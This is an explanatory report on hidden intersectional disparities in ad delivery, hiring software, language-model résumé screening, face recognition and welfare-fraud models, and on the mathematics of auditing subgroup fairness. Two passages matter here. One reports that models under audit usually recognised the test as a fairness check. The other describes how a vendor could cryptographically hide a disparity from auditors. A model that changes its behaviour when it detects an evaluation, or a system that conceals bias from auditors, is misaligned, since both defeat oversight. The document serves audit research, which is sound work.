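The best outside description of how it works comes from Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Whenever Meta has a space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Each ad competes on the basis of

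total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If Meta predicts that men are more likely to click, it can end up showing the ad mostly to men even when the advertiser asked for both sexes.

VRS compares the people who see an ad with its *eligible audience*, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each eligible user by the number of ads that person saw. It then calculates

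variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of this ad's impressions|.

The variance here is roughly the smallest share of an ad's impressions, or showings, that Meta would have to move between groups to make the audience that saw the ad match the eligible audience. It is different from the variance used in statistics. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

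When the variance is too high, VRS raises or lowers the bid for particular users to reduce it. The software that makes these adjustments receives a summary of each user and the latest variance measurement, but not the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those attributes directly. To measure the results, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

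The settlement required Meta to keep the variance low for a set proportion of housing ads. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from May to August 2024.

| | Ads required to meet the limit | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
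| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the targets are set separately for sex and race. For each ad, Meta gives the reviewer, Guidehouse, totals for men and women, and for white, Hispanic, African American and other users. It does not give a total for African American women. Guidehouse could not work out the missing figures because the six totals leave the eight combinations of sex and race free to vary in three independent ways.

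Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each account for a quarter of an ad's eligible impressions. Meta then delivers 10% of the ad's impressions to Black women, 10% to white men and 40% to each of the other two subgroups. Men and women each receive half the impressions, as do Black and white users, so the variance is zero for both sex and race. The same formula would give a variance of 30% if applied to the four subgroups. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, states that VRS does not protect against intersectional discrimination.

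None of this shows that Meta delivers ads this way, let alone on purpose. The compliance figures would look the same whether or not it did. The reviewer had only aggregated data from Meta and could not examine real users' records, so it tested the company's method on 10 million invented users. The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026.

### The external audit

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected the hair product ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men when VRS was off.

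The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

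Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With VRS, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average results of the VRS ads, which could make the system look more effective than it was. However, the estimate closely matched a separate one based on how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts, so the reduction in variance by race is probably real.

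VRS reduced variance much less in the voluntary categories, employment and credit. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users received 43–44% of its impressions. That rose to 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, close to the 60–65% without VRS. The variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing. This comparison used only one ad, so it's weaker evidence than the housing results.

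VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw it less. This is *levelling down*, in which groups become more equal because some lose and none gain.

The audit identified ways in which the settlement lets Meta choose whom to serve, but it did not look for subset targeting or measure delivery to Black women or any other combination of race and gender. The targets are based on impressions, not people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, the variance is zero. Meta then satisfies the rule by serving one member of the protected group, while every other woman misses the ad.

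Meta could also choose which ads to correct, since an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the target as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from a sample of about 33,000 political ads. The terms allow 19% of ads to miss the 10% limit for race. If those were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if Meta left out ads at random. Imana and colleagues say the terms allow this, but give no evidence that Meta has done it.

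The researchers then tried a simpler method. They split the $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in the measured group than VRS did for the same money. Unlike VRS, it reserves part of the budget for Black women specifically, although equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions. The researchers combined the results by race and by gender, so the comparison does not show how many more Black women saw the ads.

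## Have hidden subgroup disparities been found in real systems?

Researchers have found hidden subgroup disparities in real systems, though not always between combinations of race and sex. Face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than separate comparisons by sex or skin type suggested. One language model gave Black and white job candidates nearly equal scores on average but gave Black men lower scores. The largest study of a hiring vendor found adverse impact that had been hidden by averaging results across different jobs.

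### Averages across jobs

Pymetrics, a hiring software company, screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the job from that of random players in its database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the company's standard method was to recommend anyone who scored above 0.5. Employers were likely to reject the others without a person considering their applications.

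*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

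Federal guidelines, however, measure adverse impact job by job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the two patterns can cancel out completely:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
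|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 420 of 600 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Finance jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| All jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

The impact ratio for Black applicants is 1 overall but 0.6 in finance. The overall ratio hides this disparity much as parity by race and by sex hid the rejection of Black women in the pool of 1,000 applicants, except that the subgroups here combine race with job instead of sex.

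Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for hundreds of tests. By this standard, 82 of 772 positions, or 10.62%, had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.87% of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had an adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of Asian people's applications.

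The share of applications is larger than the share of positions because the 82 positions were popular, averaging almost 490 applications from Black candidates each. This is partly because the test is more likely to identify popular positions, since a gap of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance when more people apply. Without the correction for multiple tests, the count rises from 82 positions to 136.

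Pooling explains why the company's earlier analysis missed the problem, but not why its debiasing failed to prevent it. Pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained with constraints meant to do so. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they could not establish what went wrong. One likely reason is that a model can meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on the people who later apply. The company also used about 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so it often applied one model to several different pools of applicants.

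Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The study also has figures for race and sex together, which Bommasani and colleagues put in an appendix.

| | Recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
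|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 55.1% | 17 | 0.56% |
| All men | 55.7% | 1 | 0.02% |
| All Black applicants | 52.5% | 82 | 25.87% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 | 35.43% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 | 0.67% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 | 0.90% |

The recommendation rates show little sign of an intersectional gap. The rate for Black women was one point higher than for Black men, and the rates for white women and white men were almost equal. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities resemble those for race alone, regardless of the applicant's sex.

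The last column shows that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. Much of the increase from 26% probably comes from the choice of comparison. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, and splitting racial groups by sex can raise that rate but not lower it. The average ratio across positions fell even for white applicants, from 0.96 for the whole group to 0.92 for white men and 0.91 for white women. If the ratio for Black women fell below 0.8 at a few popular positions, the share of applications affected could rise a lot. Black women may still have done much worse than both Black men and white women at some positions, but totals like these would not show it.

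About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this led them to undercount adverse impact, because they missed affected applicants and had to leave out positions with too little data. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job and did not know whom the employers eventually hired. The findings come from one vendor's games, which may differ from software that reads résumés.

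The same records contain a disparity that does not depend on protected groups, so comparisons by race or sex would not identify the people affected. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but the excess appeared at every number of applications. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone whose style of play scored badly at one employer tended to score badly at the next.

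### Black men and language models

Employers can also use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to rate résumés. Researchers can test such a model without real applicants by giving it similar or identical résumés under names that suggest different races and sexes.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned work history, education, skills and names at random. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white candidates on average, a gap that falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The scores for each subgroup, relative to white men, show how it arose:

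| | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |
| Average | +0.112 | +0.038 | −0.074 |

The model lowered scores for Black men and raised them for Black women. These effects nearly cancelled out in the comparison by race, so an auditor who looked only at race would have missed most of this intersectional gap. The comparison by sex did show a clear gap, with women 0.452 points ahead, so the model would have failed a single-attribute test for sex.

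The differences are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would qualify. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. With four groups of equal size, the impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule.

In the 2025 *PNAS Nexus* version, An and colleagues extended the test to five models from four companies and estimated differences in hiring probability of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. They reported in a VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below white men.

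Black men also did worst in a test that Wilson and Caliskan report in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used three models that turn text into lists of numbers, which can be compared to measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They put different first names on 554 real résumés, matched these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% of résumés for each job. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

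| Comparison | Tests that favoured the first group | Tests that favoured the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% |

When race was left out, men had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and women in 11.1%. An auditor relying on that result would have thought being male helped, even though Black women usually had the advantage over Black men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) likewise write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that testing one attribute at a time obscures the harm to Black men.

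The racial results depend heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text, roughly in proportion to the American population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed: the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The apparent preference for white men over Black men may therefore partly reflect a preference for more common names. This objection does not apply to the comparison between Black women and Black men, because those names were about equally common from the start.

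### Disadvantages that do not add up

GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men but penalized Black men. An auditor who assumed that being Black and being a woman each lower a person's chances might expect Black women to be worst off, and compare only Black women with white men to save effort. That audit would miss the penalty for Black men.

The scores are also inconsistent with the assumption that the effects of sex and race simply add up. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. Adding those effects would put Black women 0.080 points below white men, but they scored 0.379 points above them. The difference of 0.459 points is larger than either effect.

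A penalty that falls on Black men but not on Black women or white men is consistent with Crenshaw's argument that discrimination against Black women need not be the sum of racism and sexism. Black men are an intersectional subgroup too, and a stereotype specific to them can produce such a penalty.

The subgroup that does worst seems to vary with the model and the task, so an auditor has to measure every subgroup. It is not always Black men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which models gave the least advantageous advice to people with Black women's names, across 42 prompt templates. It also cites a study of more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, in which white women's names did best.

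### Newer models

Results from older models are a poor guide to how current models behave. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidates who were identical apart from their names, for about 6,000 real job postings, and asked whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, selected candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or selected candidates with Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also selected women more often than men, by up to 5.80 points.

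GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points in this study but favoured women in the study by An and colleagues. The two teams used different jobs, résumés and answer formats, any of which might explain the reversal.

Gao and colleagues created Black and white versions of both male and female candidates, but they report the race gap and the sex gap separately. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap on either. This suggests that it does not disadvantage Black applicants as a whole or women as a whole, but a model that penalised Black women and white men and favoured Black men and white women equally would produce the same result. The team could use its data to check for this pattern, because each subgroup has about 24,000 candidates.

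Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. They made 40,726 requests, presenting 12 basic profiles in each area under 40 names. The models rated people one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%.

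The study can rule out large gaps by race, but it is less informative about combinations of race and sex. It planned four group comparisons for each area and format, while comparing its eight combinations with a reference group would take seven. With four equal subgroups, an estimate of how much the race gap differs between men and women also has twice the margin of error of the race gap itself. The study's least sensitive measure could detect a gap of 0.22 standard deviations, so it might miss an intersectional difference almost twice as large. The study also used only five names for each combination. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of the same eight combinations, so one unusual name is less likely to distort the result.

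Another problem is that the test was easy to recognize. When four profiles differed only in the candidates' names, the models tied them every time, and 89% of the time they described the task in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among profiles of varying quality, which cut that figure to 2%. Even then, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

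The way a model is asked to assess candidates can also affect how much sex bias an audit finds. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models consistently chose the candidate with a woman's name from equally qualified pairs across 70 professions, but scored women only negligibly higher when rating each CV alone. All of these audits used artificial tasks, and an employer's instructions to the model could change the results.

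### Faces

The best-known evidence of an intersectional gap comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each by sex and skin type. The table gives the error rates, and its last row adds the separate effects of sex and skin type.

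| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, if the effects added up | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |

All three products did much worse on darker-skinned women than the separate effects of skin tone and sex, added together, would predict. For Face++, darker skin made no difference to men's error rate but raised women's from 6.0% to 34.5%. Comparisons by skin tone or sex alone also showed disparities. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, so a test by sex alone would have revealed a problem but understated the error rate for darker-skinned women by about half.

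The gap shrank quickly once it was public. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The rates were higher at two companies that the first audit had not covered, at 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. Knowing which subgroup had high error rates evidently helped the three companies lower them, although they may also have tuned their products to this test.

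Police forces use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many face recognition algorithms had much higher false positive rates for some racial groups than for others, and generally higher rates for women than for men. In searches of a whole database, it found higher false positive rates for African American women.

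More recent British figures show a large intersectional gap in a system that police were using. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that searches custody photographs in the Police National Database. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced a match. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people combined rates of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

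Almost all of the excess among Black people therefore fell on Black women. A comparison by race alone would have revealed a disparity but overstated the risk to Black men more than tenfold. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing.

### Correcting one group in Amsterdam

Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine more closely. Investigators could ask for bank statements, call people in for meetings and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag burdened the applicant even if the city later approved the application. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes the project, using code from the city and results that the city calculated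 at the journalists' request.

The model used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff check the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

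| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of non-Dutch applicants to need investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, and this difference in base rates puts the measures in conflict. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

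To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities who had needed investigation and people with non-Western nationalities who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a need for investigation, which made information that stood in for nationality less useful for prediction. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

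The city did not try to correct any other disparity. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other people, and the reweighting widened the gap.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the bias the city had set out to remove. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

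Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. A threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for real applicants. That explains the excess flags overall, but not the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results, which makes small differences between the figures unreliable.

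In Smart Check, fairness did not carry over from one group to another or from test data to real use. We don't know whether the system also treated some combination of groups especially badly, because the city released results for only one characteristic at a time. For example, a non-Dutch mother belonged to one group that the correction helped and possibly to another that it harmed, and the separate totals do not show which effect was larger. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

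## Can an auditor find every mistreated subgroup?

An auditor with Amsterdam's individual records could work out in minutes how non-Dutch mothers fared, but only after thinking to check that subgroup. Kearns and colleagues study the harder case, in which the auditor has to search for the mistreated subgroup.

Their auditor receives each person's protected attributes, the system's decision and, where known, the true outcome. It does not receive the other data the system used, which a credit scoring company might keep secret.

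The auditor also needs a definition of which subgroups count. Without one the task is hopeless, because any system that wrongly rejects people is unfair to the group made up of those people. One common choice is all *conjunctions*, which are subgroups defined by a list of attribute values, such as "Black, female and over 40". A broader choice is all *linear subgroups*, or halfspaces, in which each attribute is worth a number of points and a person belongs if their total reaches a threshold.

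*Subgroup fairness* requires that, for every subgroup g in the chosen collection,

(share of all people who are in g) × |overall selection rate − selection rate of g| ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. The *auditing problem* is to find a subgroup that breaks this limit, or to report that there is none. For false positive rates, the formula compares those rates instead, and the size of g becomes the share of all people who belong to g and are truly negative cases.

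### What the score hides

In the pool of 1,000 applicants from the second section, the software selected 50% overall but only 20% of Black women. The four subgroups score as follows:

| | Share of applicants | Gap from 50% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.40 | 0.0375 | 0.015 |
| White women | 0.40 | 0.0375 | 0.015 |
| Black men | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Black women | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

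The scores are equal because multiplying a subgroup's share by its gap gives the number of places it gained or lost, divided by the total number of applicants. Each subgroup gained or lost 15 places, and 15/1,000 is 0.015. A loss of 15 places among 400 white men therefore scores the same as a loss of 15 places among 50 Black women.

This software passes at a tolerance of 0.02. If it rejected all 50 Black women, their score would still be only 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so an audit with a tolerance of 0.03 would never flag their exclusion. The formula also ignores whether a group gained or lost places, so an auditor who looks for the highest score might find white women, who gained places.

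Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, describe the weighting as a compromise made because rates are hard to estimate for small groups. Even a very large gap may prove nothing if the subgroup is small enough, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that, as subgroups shrink, the uncertainty eventually exceeds the disparity. An auditor can drop the weighting when the list of groups is short and fixed. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use the largest gap between any two groups, which here is the 40 points between Black men and Black women.

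What an auditor can find also depends on the collection of subgroups searched. Black women and white men together make up 45% of the pool, and the software selects 195 of these 450 people, or 43.3%. This group scores 0.03, twice as much as any of the four subgroups. It is neither a conjunction nor a linear subgroup, so an auditor who searched only those collections would miss it.

### Why the search is hard

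With d yes-or-no attributes there are 3^d conjunctions, because each conjunction can include an attribute as "yes", include it as "no" or leave it out. Twenty attributes give about 3.5 billion subgroups. A computer that checked a million subgroups per second would need an hour to check them all. With 30 attributes, it would need six and a half years.

Kearns and colleagues show that even an algorithm that avoids checking subgroups one by one cannot be expected to be fast on all data, because auditing is equivalent to a problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, an algorithm receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a collection of possible rules for predicting the labels. "Agnostic" means that the collection may not contain a perfect rule. "Weak" means that if some rule beats a coin toss by a given margin, the algorithm only has to find a rule that beats a coin toss by some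 smaller margin.

An auditor can treat the software's decisions as labels and try to predict them from race and sex. Each subgroup gives a rule for doing this, such as predicting "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else. That rule is right about the 40 Black women the software rejected and the 490 other people it selected, a total of 530 out of 1,000. A coin toss would be right about 500 times.

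The extra 3 percentage points are twice the score of 0.015. Whenever a system selects half of all people,

accuracy of the subgroup's rule = 1/2 + 2 × the subgroup's score,

with the two predictions swapped if the subgroup gained places. A subgroup with a large violation is therefore a good predictor of the decisions, and a good predictor describes a subgroup with a large violation. An algorithm that finds one has found the other. When the overall selection rate is not one half, the accuracy also depends on the subgroup's size, but Hsu and colleagues show that the correspondence remains exact among subgroups of equal size. An auditor can then search one size at a time.

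The equivalence also means that hardness results from learning theory apply to auditing. An auditor who could always find an unfair subgroup quickly could also quickly solve any learning problem in which half the labels are positive, by treating the labels as decisions. Kearns and colleagues cite a proof that such learning is NP-hard for conjunctions, which means that a fast general method would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof shows that even when a single conjunction predicts almost every label correctly, finding a linear rule that does slightly better than chance is still hard.

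A fast auditing algorithm might find nothing even if a system selects nearly everyone in one describable subgroup and rejects nearly everyone else. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes.

This worst-case result shows that some datasets are difficult to audit, but an employer's hiring records may not be among them. It also concerns collections of subgroups too large to list. When the subgroups can be listed, the time needed to check them grows only in proportion to their number. An auditor with two sexes and seven racial categories has 14 combinations and can check them all in a spreadsheet, so computational complexity does not excuse a company's failure to notice how it treated Black women.

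### Learning algorithms as auditors

Programmers routinely train useful models on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Auditing is a learning problem, so they can use the same tools to look for mistreated subgroups. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of attributes. Their auditor fits the regression to the system's decisions using only protected attributes, turns the result into a linear subgroup, and measures the disparity for that subgroup.

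They tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, with a model that predicted which had high rates of violent crime. They chose 18 protected attributes, mostly about the racial make-up of the residents and the police, and split each at its average to form 36 marginal groups. They then trained the model to have similar false positive rates across those groups, which brought every disparity below 0.03.

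The regression nevertheless found a linear subgroup, containing about two-thirds of the communities, whose false positive rate was 0.26 above the overall rate. These were roughly the communities whose police forces had relatively many Black or Hispanic officers or relatively few Asian ones. The experiment compares communities, not individuals, but it shows that a simple method can find a large violation that 36 separate tests missed.

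If such a method finds a subgroup, anyone can confirm the violation by counting, but if it finds nothing, either the system is fair or the method failed. It can easily fail in the pool of 1,000 applicants. Black women are a linear subgroup there, because only they reach a threshold of two when being Black and being a woman each count for one point. But the software selects half of all women and half of all Black applicants, so a linear regression on race and sex gives both attributes a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance for everyone. With a tolerance of 0.01, an auditor using the regression would miss a violation of 0.015 in the collection it was meant to search.

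Adding "Black woman" as a third attribute would fix this, but then the auditor has already guessed where to look.

### Guarantees for special kinds of data

Hsu and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm can come with a guarantee when the data are well behaved. They assumed that each attribute follows a bell curve, independently of the others, and considered only linear subgroups whose boundary passes through the average person, so that each contains exactly half the population. For any fixed margin of error, their algorithm finds a subgroup whose disparity is within that margin of the largest among these subgroups, in time that grows as a power of the number of attributes. An auditor can also test whether the data are close enough to a bell curve without adding much to the running time.

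This was the first such guarantee for a collection of subgroups too large to list, but it is far from practical. The power grows steeply as the margin ε shrinks. One step uses statistics of an order proportional to 1/ε⁴, so a margin of 0.1 implies a power of roughly 10,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee's assumptions also don't fit real applicant data, because race and sex do not follow bell curves and Black women are not half of any ordinary applicant pool.

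Relaxing the restriction on size makes auditing hard again, even with bell-curve data. Hsu and colleagues prove this by assuming that *Learning With Errors*, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to tell whether a list of numbers is random or follows a secret equation with some noise added. They convert the numbers into decisions so that every linear subgroup has the same selection rate if the numbers are random, but some linear subgroup has a slightly different rate if they follow the equation. An auditor who could distinguish the two cases in reasonable time could therefore solve the cryptographic problem, so if that problem is hard, even detecting whether any subgroup is mistreated is hard too.

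In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) extend this to subgroups that contain exactly half the population. The 2024 algorithm still works for a fixed margin of error, but under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can make that margin much smaller as the number of attributes grows.

A vendor could in principle use this construction to hide a small disparity against a targeted subgroup. Having chosen the secret equation, the vendor would know which subgroup the decisions disadvantaged, but an auditor without the equation could not tell the decisions from random ones. However, the disparity in the proof shrinks as the number of attributes grows.

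### Exact search

Some newer methods aim for a definite answer on the data at hand, without guaranteeing that they will run quickly on every dataset. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of people, such as those selected and those rejected. For each conjunction, it calculates the share of each set that belongs to it. The *maximum subgroup discrepancy* is the largest difference between the two shares across all conjunctions.

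In the pool of 1,000, Black women are 10 of the 500 people selected (2%) and 40 of the 500 rejected (8%), a difference of 6 percentage points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this difference always equals

score / (overall selection rate × overall rejection rate),

here 0.015 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.06. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures pick out the same worst subgroup. The newer measure also has the older one's blind spot, since the difference is 6 points for all four subgroups.

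It can be estimated reliably with a number of people that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for several standard distance measures that number grows exponentially. With 10 yes-or-no attributes, the formula that Němeček and colleagues prove requires about 76,000 people in each set to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the true discrepancy is at most 5 points above the measured one. With 20 attributes, it requires about 140,000.

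To find the worst conjunction, they use *mixed-integer optimisation*, a general technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each attribute value has a switch that is 1 if the subgroup's description includes it and 0 if not. Each person has a variable that the constraints force to 1 if the person fits the description. Software called a solver searches for the switch settings that produce the largest difference. It can rule out many descriptions at once by calculating that none of them could produce a larger difference than the largest found so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no conjunction in the data is worse, which a regression cannot do.

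Němeček and colleagues tested the method on American census data with 3 to 14 protected attributes, about 10,000 to 380,000 people, and about 1,200 to more than 5 billion subgroups. They ignored subgroups of fewer than ten people. Within ten minutes, the solver found the worst subgroup and proved that it was the worst in all but 13 runs, which involved many attributes and many people. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) packages the search as a Python toolkit that can also test one named subgroup against a tolerance.

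The 2026 work on mixed-integer optimisation used five Californian census datasets and compared the solver with GerryFair, the regression-based auditor from Kearns and colleagues.

| Outcome in the data | People | Protected attributes | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time to work | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Moving home | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 |
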